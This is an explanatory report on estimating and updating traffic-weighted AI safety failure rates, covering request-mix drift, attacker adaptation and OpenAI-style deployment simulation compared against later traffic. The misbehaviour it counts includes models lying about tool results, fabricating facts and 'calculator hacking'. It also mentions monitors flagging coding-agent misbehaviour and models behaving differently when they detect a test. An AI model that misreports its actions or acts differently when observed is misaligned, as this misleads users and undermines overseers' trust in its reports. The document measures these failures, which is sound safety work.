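# Keeping traffic-weighted safety estimates current as usage shifts and attackers adapt

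## What a traffic-weighted safety rate is and which parts of it can change

A traffic-weighted safety rate is an estimate of how often an AI assistant's responses fail a stated safety standard in real use. Each kind of request counts in proportion to its share of actual traffic. Because failures are rare, developers tend to express the rate per 100,000 responses. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), the safety report released with a family of models, gives an expected rate of about 8.6 harassment policy violations per 100,000 conversation turns for the flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

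A traffic-weighted safety rate describes a particular period. People start using an assistant for new things, attackers learn what works against it, and the developer keeps changing the product, so an estimate from March traffic may be a poor guide to June. The size of any error depends on which part of the estimate has changed.

### Why developers also count failures in ordinary traffic

The more familiar kind of safety test is a collection of hard prompts, which testers write or select because the prompts are likely to make a model fail. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says developers have used such tests both to stress a model in situations that almost never arise and to learn what it does wrong in general and how often it will do so after release. Hard prompts work well for stress testing but poorly for estimating frequency, because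 a failure score on them doesn't measure how many people send similar prompts.

The gap is large in practice. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared OpenAI's hard-prompt scores with the failure rates they later measured in ChatGPT traffic. GPT-5.4 failed on 16.9% of the hard prompts about graphic violence and 6.7% of those about sexual content. In real traffic, sexual content failures were more common, at 110.2 per 100,000 turns against 13.7 for violence. On non-violent wrongdoing, such as help with fraud, the model failed none of the hard prompts but failed 11.4 times per 100,000 turns in real traffic.

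Hard prompts only weakly predicted whether a new model would do better or worse than the last one. Williams and colleagues looked at 13 cases in which the real rate for some category changed by a factor of 1.5 or more between successive models, and the hard prompts predicted the right direction in seven. Three of the six misses concerned extremism, where no model had failed any hard prompts, so the scores could not change. In another miss, the failure rate on hard prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1% while the rate in real traffic fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000. Deployment simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of the 13 cases. In this method, the developer takes recent real conversations, regenerates the last reply with the new model and counts the failures.

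Developers still need to test models on hard prompts. OpenAI says its traffic-based method can measure failure rates down to about one in 200,000 messages, and a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million. Such a rare failure can still do serious harm if it gives someone a working recipe for a weapon. A traffic-weighted rate also counts every failure equally, however severe, unless the standard itself specifies a level of severity. Developers therefore publish both traffic-weighted rates and failure rates on hard prompts, and readers have to distinguish them.

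### The formula and its terms

The rate for a period t is a weighted sum:

R(t) = Σₖ w(k,t) × r(k,t)

Here k indexes the request groups, which are classes of requests that the person making the estimate weights as one unit, such as medical questions or attempts to obtain harmful instructions. The weight w(k,t) is group k's share of traffic in period t. The weights sum to one and together make up the request mix. The group failure rate r(k,t) is the share of responses within the group that fail the safety standard.

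Each request has to fall into exactly one group, or the sum will count some failures twice. Published categories sometimes overlap. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.05% showed signs of suicidal thinking and 0.03% showed heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. Some messages showed more than one of these, so anyone using the three shares as weights would first have to assign each overlapping message to a single group.

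A safety rate also needs to define which traffic it covers and what unit it counts. Williams and colleagues' ChatGPT rates exclude temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with file attachments and everything sent through OpenAI's API. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a rate per task for coding agents. In a simulation of 54,218 past internal tasks, a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour by GPT-6 Astra in 34 (0.063%) and by GPT-5.6 Sol in 73 (0.135%). These percentages are not comparable to a rate per chat reply, because one task can involve hundreds of actions.

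A grader is the model or person that decides whether a response counts as a failure. When failures are this rare, even a few grader errors can greatly distort the measured rate. If the true rate is 9 per 100,000 and the grader wrongly flags one in 10,000 acceptable responses, the false alarms add about 10 per 100,000, making the measured rate roughly double the true one.

A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model give help that its developer trained it to refuse. Jailbreaks are a tiny part of traffic, but they largely determine the failure rate of the group in which users are trying to do harm.

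An evaluator can estimate R(t) without dividing traffic into groups. A uniform random sample of conversations contains each group in roughly its true proportion, so the share of failures in the sample estimates the weighted rate. OpenAI's simulations work this way. Groups are needed to sample rare requests more heavily, update an old estimate without redoing it, or find out why the overall rate has changed.

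### Four things that can change

The formula has two terms for each group, but at least four different things in the world can alter the result.

The weights can change. Williams and colleagues list new applications, world events, new third-party tools and seasonal patterns of use as causes. They also list privacy updates, which can change what data a developer can sample even if users behave as before. Change in the request mix over time is called mix drift.

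Group failure rates can change even when the assistant stays the same, because people within a group, especially attackers, may begin to ask for different things. Attacker adaptation is a change, in response to a defence, in what attackers send and how often it works. If a new jailbreak spreads, the harmful-intent group's share of traffic may stay the same while many more of its requests succeed.

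The deployed system can change. It combines a model with a system prompt (standing instructions that the developer places before the conversation) and filters that may block a request or a reply. A developer can change the prompt or the filters between model releases. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates varied from week to week under a single model, but they could not attribute the variation to users alone because the system prompt was also updated in those weeks. Differences between systems also limit which test results can be reused. OpenAI runs its jailbreak evaluations on GPT-6 Astra without the production safeguards, so those failure rates cannot serve as r for the product that people use.

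Finally, the measurement can change. A new grader, a rewritten policy or a different sampling pipeline can shift the reported rate even when the answers users receive are no better or worse.

Re-weighting an estimate means multiplying the old group failure rates by new traffic shares, so it corrects only the weights. It is attractive because it takes little work: someone has to sort recent requests into groups, but nobody has to generate or grade new responses. Without new graded responses, though, re-weighting can't detect changes in the group failure rates, r. A more effective jailbreak, a weaker filter or a stricter grader makes the old rates wrong, and new weights don't correct them.

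Even for mix drift, re-weighting can miss a change if the groups are too broad. For example, medical questions could keep the same share of traffic but shift from colds towards lethal doses. With one medical group, w stays constant while r rises, so re-weighting misses the change entirely. If the two kinds of question have separate groups, the shift changes the weights, and re-weighting accounts for it. Whether a shift counts as a change in mix or in rate therefore depends partly on how the groups are defined.

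Covariate shift is a change in the inputs while the relation between input and outcome stays the same. Concept drift (also called concept shift or outcome shift) is a change in the outcome for the same input. Mix drift is a covariate shift if each group's failure rate stays the same. A model update is concept drift, since the same prompt now has a different chance of failure. Switching to a new grader looks the same in the data. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) calls concept shift the difficult case. One way to see why is that re-weighting, which takes little work, corrects for covariate shift but not for concept shift.

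New jailbreaks are hard to classify in this scheme. A prompt that nobody had sent before is a new input, so its arrival is strictly a covariate shift, but at the level of groups it appears as a rise in r. Calling it a covariate shift is of little practical help because, as *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) points out, one can compare outcomes before and after a shift only on inputs that occur in both periods. If the old data contain nothing like the new inputs, someone may have to collect and label new examples.

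### A worked example

Take an assistant with three request groups. The numbers are invented, and chosen to be easy to follow.

| Request group | Share of traffic | Failures per 100,000 responses in the group | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests | 98.9% | 2 | 2.0 |
| Sensitive requests | 1.0% | 200 | 2.0 |
| Harmful-intent requests | 0.1% | 5,000 | 5.0 |
| All traffic | 100% | | about 9 |

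The harmful-intent group makes up a thousandth of the traffic but produces more than half of the failures. Both its share of the traffic and its failure rate can change.

| What happens | Total per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Nothing changes | about 9 |
| Harmful-intent share rises from 0.1% to 0.3%, at the expense of everyday requests | about 19 |
| Harmful-intent failure rate doubles, from 5,000 to 10,000 | about 14 |
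| Both | about 34 |

The two changes add 10 and 5 when they happen separately, and 25 when they happen together. The missing 10 comes from the interaction: the extra harmful requests also fail at the new, higher rate. Written out, with Δ for the change in a quantity, the rise in R is

Σ Δw × r(old) + Σ w(old) × Δr + Σ Δw × Δr

which here comes to 10 for the mix, 5 for the rate and 10 for the interaction.

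Other ways of dividing up the 25 can make the same event look different. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard version with two terms, which first changes the inputs under the old outcomes and then changes the outcomes under the new inputs. Here it assigns 10 to covariate shift and 15 to outcome shift, because it counts the interaction with the outcomes. Changing the rates first would give 5 for the rate and 20 for the mix. All three accounts are arithmetically correct, but keeping the interaction separate prevents anyone from making users or attackers look more to blame by choosing the order.

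The split also shows what re-weighting would achieve. If both changes happen and the developer updates only the weights, the new estimate is 19 when the truth is 34. The developer has done some honest work, the figure has gone up, and it is still too low by a factor of 1.8. (Throughout, errors of this kind appear as multiplicative errors: the larger of forecast and outcome divided by the smaller.)

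The total alone would not show why the rate changed. A rate of 19 could come from three times as many harmful requests, or from the same number of harmful requests with a failure rate of 15,000. Re-weighting would correct the estimate in the first case but not in the second. A steady total is not much reassurance either, because R would stay at 9 if the harmful-intent share doubled while the group's failure rate halved. Singh and colleagues make a similar point about a hypothetical medical algorithm that is 85% accurate in one hospital and 83% accurate in another. That small difference in the average can hide a large and harmful one for some group of patients.

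A small shift in traffic can change the estimate a lot. In the second row of the table, only 0.2% of requests changed group, but the overall rate more than doubled. That 0.2% is the total variation distance between the two mixes, the share of traffic that would have to change group to turn one into the other. This distance alone is a poor warning sign because it doesn't reflect which groups the requests moved between. If the same 0.2% had moved from everyday to sensitive requests, the overall rate would have risen by only 0.4 per 100,000, about a twenty-fifth as much. The more dangerous shift is also hard to detect in a small sample. Among 1,000 requests, the harmful-intent group would grow from about one to about three, which could easily be chance.

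Anyone using a figure like 9 per 100,000 needs to know how out of date it already is, given its sampling window (the dates between which the developer collected the conversations behind it). They also need to know how often it needs a refresh, that is, a new estimate of the weights, the group failure rates or both from newer traffic. Because refreshes cost money and need access to private conversations, it also matters whether a fixed test mix, a set of test prompts whose composition never changes between measurements, could replace some of them.

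## Measuring how fast the request mix moves

The basic way to measure how fast the weights in a safety estimate go out of date is to compute the total variation distance between the request mixes of two periods. Comparing only two periods is rarely enough, though, because a slow trend, a seasonal cycle or a sudden jump can all produce the same distance.

### From two samples to a distance

The evaluator fixes a list of request groups, draws a random sample of requests from each period and has the same classifier sort both samples. The distance is half the sum of the changes in share, ignoring their signs:

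D = ½ Σₖ |w(k,2) − w(k,1)|

Period 1 comes before period 2. D is the total share of traffic gained by the request types that grew, which equals the total share lost by those that shrank. If medical questions rise from 10% to 14% of traffic while writing falls by three percentage points and coding by one, D is 4%.

Two samples from the same week will also differ by chance. With K groups and n requests in each sample, the average distance due to chance is at most about √((K − 1)/(πn)), which comes from adding up the typical sampling error in each group's share. This average is largest when all the groups are the same size.

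| Groups in the list | 1,000 requests per period | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.4% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| 30 | 9.6% | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 17.8% | 5.6% | 1.8% |

So an evaluator with 30 groups and 1,000 requests per period could measure nearly 10% drift in traffic that hadn't moved at all.

With real data, shuffling is safer than using the formula. The evaluator pools the two samples, randomly splits the requests into two groups of the original sizes, computes D between the groups, and repeats this a thousand times. If the real D is larger than almost all the shuffled values, chance is a poor explanation. One person's requests tend to resemble each other, so each user's requests should stay together in the shuffle. Otherwise the shuffled values of D will be too small.

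Classifier mistakes usually make D too small. If a classifier often confuses legal questions with financial ones, it hides some of the movement between the two. Mistakes can't increase the underlying distance as long as the chance of each mistake depends only on the true group. Merging groups can't increase it either. But changing the classifier or sampling method can create apparent drift when the request mix hasn't moved. For example, some of the reported shares changed when OpenAI switched its published usage data from sampling conversations to sampling messages.

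### Copilot in 2024: newcomers changed the mix

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) measured a large shift in what people used Bing Copilot, the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine, to do. They sampled about 1,000 conversations a day from April to September 2024 and had a language model assign each to one of nine purposes. The figures are too old to describe current use, but they provide a good worked example.

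| Purpose | First ten days | Last ten days | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information lookup (simple factual questions) | 62.4% | 49.2% | −13.2 |
| Information gathering (more complex research) | 12.7% | 19.2% | +6.5 |
| Text generation | 6.1% | 11.6% | +5.5 |
| Website navigation | 5.3% | 1.7% | −3.6 |
| The other five purposes together | 13.5% | 18.3% | +4.8 |

The two falling purposes together lost 16.8 points, so at least 16.8% of the sampled traffic shifted to other purposes in six months. If any of the other five purposes also lost share, the true figure is higher. With samples of this size, chance would account for at most about 1.6 points. The classifier was far from perfect. In earlier work with closely related instructions, agreement with human labels for purpose was 0.57, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

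The 16.8% probably overstates how much Copilot's traffic as a whole shifted. Hicke and Tomlinson wanted to follow people from their first conversation, so they dropped everyone who had used Copilot in the first three months of 2024. The sample consists of people who arrived, or came back, after 1 April. Including longer-standing users with settled habits would have reduced the measured change.

Habits do seem to settle early. Hicke and Tomlinson also compared the first quarter of each person's active days with the last, for 11,905 users. Across their measures, the population changed about three times as much as individuals did. People active on ten days or fewer showed no significant change in what they used Copilot for. Among people active on only one to four days, later arrivals differed from earlier ones in the same direction as the overall trend. The mix had moved mainly because people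 with different habits kept joining.

This makes user growth an early warning, and the arithmetic is simple. If newcomers send a share s of all requests and everyone else keeps the old mix, then

D(whole service) = s × D(newcomers against existing users)

If newcomers send 20% of requests, and 40% of their requests would have to change group to match the existing mix, then the mix for the whole service has shifted by 8%. A developer can see sign-ups on the day they happen and label a few thousand of the newcomers' requests well before those requests make up a fifth of the traffic.

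Data from Claude, Anthropic's assistant, show a similar pattern. In its March *Economic Index* report, Anthropic (2026) found that the newest users devoted 44% of their conversations to personal matters, compared with 38% for people who had signed up a year earlier. Some of that gap may be survivorship bias, since the data exclude people who tried Claude a year earlier and stopped using it.

There is also evidence that individual users' habits change. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that, six months after signing up, users had doubled the number of distinct tasks they had tried. That count is cumulative, so it would rise even for someone who tried a new task once and then returned to old habits. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) provides stronger evidence. It measured how evenly each participant's conversations were spread over topics and found that the spread increased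 steadily, with a marked rise after the release of GPT-4o. Participants also brought up health and mental health more over time. An alarm based only on sign-ups would miss these changes, which involve groups that matter a good deal for safety.

### Comparing prompts without a list of groups

When people start sending a new kind of request, a classifier with a fixed list of groups has to put it into an old group or into "other", so D may barely change.

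Embedding-based measures don't need a list. An embedding is a string of numbers that a language model assigns to a text, so that similar texts get similar numbers. MAUVE, which researchers first used to judge machine-written text, sorts the embeddings from two samples into clusters and compares how often each sample falls into each cluster. It gives a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means the two samples are alike. MAUVE can detect new subjects, languages and changes in style that nobody thought to list.

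Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, applied MAUVE and three other measures to WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI models from April 2023 to May 2024. Their framework, LENS, compares samples of 1,000 prompts in 192 settings: 64 across time, 56 across user groups and 72 across places such as California, Paris and Tokyo. Random pairs of samples averaged 0.96, the chance baseline. The mean was 0.61 between user groups, 0.54 across time and 0.05 between places. The score across time fell as the gap between samples grew, and 0.54 is an average over many gaps, so it can't be converted to a monthly rate.

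The score also can't be converted into a share of traffic. Nobody can tell from a score of 0.54 which requests became more common, whether they were risky, or what to put into the weighted sum. When Seegmiller and Preum read pairs of prompts from different periods, they noticed that the later ones tended to be longer and had more explicit formatting instructions. Those changes are real, but they may not affect how often a model fails a safety standard.

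Some of the drift may not come from ordinary users. One of Seegmiller and Preum's examples of a later prompt asks the model to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Hicke and Tomlinson, who studied a larger release of WildChat, found 145,547 conversations that began with nearly the same text. If copies of one template are common enough, they can lower a MAUVE score by themselves. The very low score between places may have a similar problem, because Seegmiller and Preum restricted their study to English, but their example from Paris is in French.

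LENS also tests performance. Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned three small models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on prompts from one setting and compared each with an "oracle", the same base model fine-tuned on prompts that matched the test. GPT-4o judged which response was better. The mismatched models lost 44% of comparisons across time and won 37%. They lost about 88% across user groups and across places. These results measure answer quality in small models, not safety failures, and they don't show that a large assistant would get worse by a similar amount.

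These results do show that more drift, as measured by MAUVE, need not mean more harm. The user groups were slightly more alike than the time periods, but the loss rate was twice as high across user groups as across time periods. The test design may partly explain this, because the oracle in the tests across time was also trained on data from the earlier months.

MAUVE works best as an alarm alongside D. If MAUVE drops well below its chance baseline while D does not change, someone should read prompts from the clusters that grew. If those prompts are a new kind of request, the evaluator can add a group to the list and relabel the older sample with the new list, so that the two periods stay comparable.

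### Slow trends, seasonal cycles and jumps

Slow trends in chatbot use can add up to large changes. According to TechSpot, information-seeking grew from 14% to 24% of ChatGPT messages after July 2024. Campaign Asia's *ChatGPT use is shifting from work to daily life, study finds* reports that multimedia, which includes making images, rose from 2% to just over 7% in a year. Those two gains alone put D at about 15% or more for the year. Copilot's mix moved at least as far in half the time, but the two speeds aren't directly comparable because the lists of groups differ, and a finer list gives a larger distance.

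Users are changing along with topics. OpenAI found in June 2026 that people who write mainly in a language other than English had become more than half of ChatGPT's active users. Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese had gained the most relative to their shares in July 2023. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that users over 35 gained more than ten percentage points of message share within a year in France and in Czechia. Requests also differ by country. Multimedia accounted for 7.8% of messages worldwide in the second quarter of 2026, but more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia. When a service grows quickly in a new country or language, the newcomer formula applies, and the distance between newcomers and existing users is likely to be large.

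Requests are also slowly moving from chat to other products. Campaign Asia reports that technical help fell from 12% to around 5% of ChatGPT messages in a year. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026), the company's coding agent, Codex, is probably drawing technical work away from ChatGPT, and OpenAI's consumer usage data exclude Codex. Anthropic saw a similar shift between August 2025 and February 2026, when the share of computing and mathematical tasks fell by 18% on the Claude.ai website and rose by 14% in traffic through its API, the interface that developers build on. An estimate that covers only chat would miss requests that have moved to products where a model may act with less supervision.

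Agents also make it harder to count requests. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, splits a job into many small API calls, and Anthropic's classifier labels each one as a separate task. In Anthropic (2026), the June edition of the same index, the median chat conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session that produced a blog post contained a single human prompt. If people move between chat and Claude Code, the weights per turn change even though they want the same article.

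The request mix can change more within a week than over a season. Personal use makes up around 35% of Claude conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. By comparison, between November 2025 and February 2026, personal use rose from 35% to 42% and coursework fell from 19% to 12%, which moved the mix of work, personal and coursework use by a distance of 7%. Comparing a Tuesday with a Saturday would therefore show about twice as much drift as Anthropic found between autumn and winter. Emotional support and medical questions become more common at weekends, so a safety estimate based only on weekday samples will give them too little weight.

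School terms produce a slower cycle. *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (2025) shows that questions to computer science course assistants peaked before midterm and final exams and fell during the autumn break. The effect is weaker but still visible in a general assistant. In *It's About Time*, Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot from January to September 2025 and found that science and language learning fell in the rankings over the summer while entertainment rose. They published ranks rather than shares, so D can't be calculated from their data. Winter holidays also explain some of the fall in Claude coursework. Anthropic also attributes its changing mix to a rise in sign-ups that brought more casual users, and two samples three months apart aren't enough to separate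 the two causes.

The request mix can also change much faster, within a day or two. Tax questions to Claude were eight times as common on 14 April 2026 as on an average day in May, stayed about as high on the 15th, the US filing deadline, and dropped sharply on the 16th. If only those two days were unusual, the monthly average would rise by just under half, so a monthly sample would show a mild increase instead of an eightfold one. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found a similar one-day spike in relationship conversations on Valentine's Day. For events with known dates, such as elections, developers can at least plan extra sampling.

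A new feature can cause a jump that partly lasts. The multimedia share of ChatGPT requests spiked in April 2025, after OpenAI released new image generation, and was still above 7% that summer. On Copilot, by contrast, desktop requests to create art and designs ranked third or fourth for two months in 2025 and then dropped out of the top ten. Costa-Gomes and colleagues suggest that public interest in image generation was behind it. It isn't possible to tell from early data after a launch which of these patterns will follow.

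Automated traffic can jump even when what people want hasn't changed. In Anthropic's API data, the shares of sales outreach and automated trading workflows each at least doubled in the three months to February 2026. WildChat has more extreme cases. Prompts built on shared templates make up 39% of its larger release, and most of the most common templates arrived in spikes after September 2024. One template accounts for 6.3% of the collection. An evaluator who finds a jump should check how many accounts it came from before treating it as a change in demand.

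The evaluator needs a series of samples to separate the three kinds of change. Sampling whole weeks removes the weekly cycle, and comparing each month with the same month a year earlier removes most of the effect of school terms and holidays. The remaining change is the trend plus any jump that lasted. Daily counts show the jumps directly. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers July 2024 to September 2026, long enough to compare most months with the same month a year earlier. Anthropic moved from occasional seven-day samples to continuous sampling in its June 2026 report, which allowed it to detect the tax spike.

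### Why small dangerous groups need their own count

Even a well-measured D is nearly useless for the rarest groups. No group's share can rise by more than D, but that limit is loose for small groups. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thinking. With a D of only 1%, a group of that size could grow to 1.05% of traffic, 21 times its old share. A more realistic tripling, from 0.05% to 0.15%, would move D by 0.1 percentage points. With 30 groups and 100,000 requests per period, chance alone can produce a D ten times as large. As in the three-group example earlier, a shift this small can still change the safety rate a great deal if the group fails often.

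Counting the group separately works better. OpenAI samples 100,000 requests a month for its usage data. In a sample that size, a group with a 0.05% share would appear about 50 times. If its share doubled, the count would rise to about 100, a difference of four standard errors. A group with a 0.01% share would go from about 10 to 20, and a difference that large occurs by chance roughly one time in fifteen. Someone tracking twenty groups of that size would get a false alarm in most months.

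For groups that rare, a developer has to run a classifier over far more traffic, perhaps all of it, and false alarms then distort the count as they do with a grader. If the true share is 0.05% and the classifier wrongly flags one ordinary request in a thousand, a doubling of the dangerous group raises the flagged share only from about 0.15% to 0.20%. The flagged share can also rise without any increase in dangerous requests, for instance because more crime novelists have joined. The developer can correct for false alarms by carefully reviewing a random sample of flagged requests in each period. Multiplying the flagged share by the proportion that reviewers confirm gives the share of real cases the classifier caught. Estimating how many it missed takes a separate, large sample of unflagged requests.

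Published usage studies can't supply these weights. OpenAI's usage data exclude banned accounts, deleted conversations, and users who opted out of model training. These exclusions are reasonable for studying how people use ChatGPT, but they remove some of the people most likely to have sent harmful requests.

The evaluator should record the number of requests in each dangerous group as well as the group's share of traffic. If ordinary newcomers increase total traffic by half and the number of harmful requests stays the same, the harmful share falls by a third. The traffic-weighted rate then improves, even though as many people receive a harmful answer as before.

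## Checking old estimates against later traffic

Drift in the request mix matters for safety only if it makes an estimate wrong. A developer can check this directly by keeping an old estimate and measuring the same rate in later traffic. Williams and colleagues did this for successive ChatGPT models, using deployment simulation to forecast the rates. Their data also show how accurate the previous model's measured rate would have been as a forecast.

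### How deployment simulation works

Suppose GPT-5.2 is in use and GPT-5.4 is about to replace it. The developer takes five steps:

1. Sample user messages at random from recent GPT-5.2 conversations. Keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message, and discard the rest.
2. Have GPT-5.4 write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to the live product.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
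4. Freeze the list of failure categories and the grader's instructions, then count the failures. The share of replies that fail is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real GPT-5.4 conversations and compare.

The replay weights the new model's failure rate in each group by that group's share of the old requests. This accounts for the change of model, but the forecast can still be wrong if the mix of groups shifts or if what people ask within a group changes.

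The replay also stops after one reply, so it can't show a user who is refused, rephrases and tries again. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments and saw no meaningful improvement in the estimates.

They used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, all of them "Thinking" models, which reason before they answer.

| Model | Sampling window | Conversations |
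|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August to 11 November 2025 | about 200,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November to 9 December 2025 | about 200,000 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026 | about 200,000 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 to 26 March 2026 | about 700,000 |

The team tracked 20 categories of failure. Eleven cover disallowed content, such as hate or sexual content, and nine cover misaligned behaviour, such as inventing a tool's results. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies.

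A model may behave better when it detects a test, but replayed conversations seem to avoid most of this problem. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to pick out tests, it flagged 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones, compared with at least 98.9% of the items in each conventional test set.

### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI puts the median multiplicative error at 1.5×, so half of the forecasts were at least that far off.

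Across 60 pairs of category and release, forecasts and outcomes had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to achieve here because some failures are a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that gets the rough order right will score well. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates carried over unchanged.

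Simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 large changes (1.5× or more) in disallowed content, while hard prompts predicted seven. Simulation missed only the change in sexual content for GPT-5.2, where the simulated rate fell from 56.2 to 37.8 per 100,000 while the real rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7. Across all 27 changes, including smaller ones, simulation was right about 20 and hard prompts about 16.

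The size of a change was harder to predict. Among those 13 cases, simulation correctly predicted eight rises but understated seven of them. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, for instance, the real rate of hateful content rose from 11.4 to 38.0 per 100,000, while the simulated rate rose only from 12.2 to 20.2. Developers should probably plan for a larger rise than the simulation forecasts.

### The previous model's rate did about as well

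A persistence forecast assumes that GPT-5.4 will fail as often as GPT-5.2 did, so it needs only an old measurement. Williams and colleagues preregistered, as their main hypothesis, that simulation would beat this forecast. The data did not support the hypothesis. Simulation was better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse.

These seven categories show how mixed the results were. Rates are per 100,000 replies.

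| Category | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, simulated | GPT-5.4, measured | Error of old rate | Error of simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.1× | 1.7× |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2× | 1.2× |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 2.2× | 1.6× |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 5.1× | 3.5× |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 3.2× | 1.0× |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 1.2× | 2.5× |
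| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 3.2× | 21× |

Calculator hacking is a model's habit of using its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search.

The formal test used a different score from the multiplicative error. For a forecast p and K failures among N replies, the score is

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

The score is high when the forecast gave the observed count a low probability, so lower is better. To compare the two methods, the team averaged the difference in score across the 20 categories. They then flipped the signs of the differences in every possible combination, about a million in all, to see how often chance would favour simulation at least as much as the real data did. This happened in about two-thirds of the combinations (p = 0.66).

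Common failures largely determine this score. The simulation scored about 0.0016 worse than the old rates on fabricated facts and calculator hacking combined, but 0.0010 better on lying about tools. The other 17 categories together added only about 0.00005. Multiplicative error gives every category equal weight, and on that measure the median for GPT-5.4 was about 1.5× for both methods. These results, from 20 categories, don't establish which method is more accurate.

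This comparison is the best guide here to how out of date last quarter's rate is. In the roughly ten weeks between the midpoints of the GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 windows, 11 of the 20 rates changed by 1.5× or more. Seven changed by more than 2×, and four of those by more than 3×. If an old measurement was 20 per 100,000, these data suggest roughly even odds that the current rate is between 13 and 31.

Earlier releases look similar. Across all three model transitions, the median change in rate for the nine disallowed-content categories that the paper compares with hard prompts was also 1.5×, and eight of the 27 changes exceeded 2×. The largest was 17.9×, in extremism, where the rate rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000. At rates this low, a handful of cases can make that much difference.

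The total rate changed less than most of the category rates. GPT-5.2's 11 disallowed-content rates sum to about 242 per 100,000 and GPT-5.4's to about 312, a change of 1.3×, though some replies may be counted twice in these sums. An overall rate can therefore stay fairly current while several of its category rates go badly out of date.

These changes reflect a new model as well as new traffic, so they don't isolate the effect of age. Simulation is still useful despite the tie, because it beat the old rate in eight of the 11 categories that changed by 1.5× or more. It did so in only three of the nine that changed less. Williams and colleagues attribute this pattern to a fixed bias in their replay, which matters most where the old rate was already nearly right. But nobody knows beforehand which categories will change a lot, and a persistence forecast can never predict a rise.

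One remedy is to use simulation only to estimate the change between models. The developer simulates both models and multiplies the old measured rate by the ratio of the new simulated rate to the old one. Any bias that affects both simulations equally then cancels, which is why OpenAI compares simulated rates with each other in the GPT-5.6 card. When this method is applied after the fact to the 27 disallowed-content cases, the median error is about 1.4×, compared with 1.5× or slightly more for either method alone. The gain is small, and the calculation uses rounded figures.

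### When the team fixed its forecasts

OpenAI's summary describes the GPT-5.4 predictions as registered in advance. According to the paper, the team registered a first set in early March, improved the replay after the model's release, and registered a revised set on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April, so the team made the revised predictions after the release but without having seen the outcomes.

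Even the timing of the first set is slightly unclear. Williams and colleagues date it to 6 March and say it came before release, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) is dated 5 March. The measurement window opened on 12 March, seven days after deployment, which also implies a release on 5 March. A time-zone difference might explain the discrepancy.

After seeing the outcomes, the team found two mistakes. One had made the hard-prompt forecasts too weak. The other was a copying error in the old rate for fabricated facts, which the team had entered as 74 per 100,000 when it was 267.7. Williams and colleagues report the comparison with the persistence forecast at each stage:

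| Forecasts | Categories in which simulation did better | p |
|---|---|---|
| First set, early March | 11 of 20 | 0.64 |
| Revised set, 20 April | 12 of 20 | 0.20 |
| After corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 |

Simulation did not significantly beat persistence at any stage. It did beat forecasts from hard prompts, with a final p-value of 0.047, but that result is less secure than it looks because the team corrected the comparison after seeing the outcomes. The team therefore does not call it confirmatory. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective from the start.

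### Separating old conversations from an imperfect replay

A forecast can miss for two reasons. People may have changed what they ask since the old conversations, or the replay may differ from the live product. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues separated these with an extra simulation in which GPT-5.4 replied to conversations from its own deployment. That gives three rates for each category:

- A: GPT-5.4 replying, in simulation, to the older GPT-5.2 conversations (the forecast)
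- B: GPT-5.4 replying, in simulation, to conversations from its own deployment
- C: GPT-5.4's measured rate in the real product

Between A and B only the conversations differ, so A/B gives the error from using older conversations. B and C have the same model and the same source of traffic, so B/C gives the error from the replay. The two multiply to give the full error:

A/C = A/B × B/C

The two errors can also partly cancel, so a forecast can be good even when both of its components are bad. If A is 10, B is 20 and C is 15, the older conversations halve the estimate and the replay inflates it by a third. The final error is 1.5×, smaller than the 2× error from the older conversations alone.

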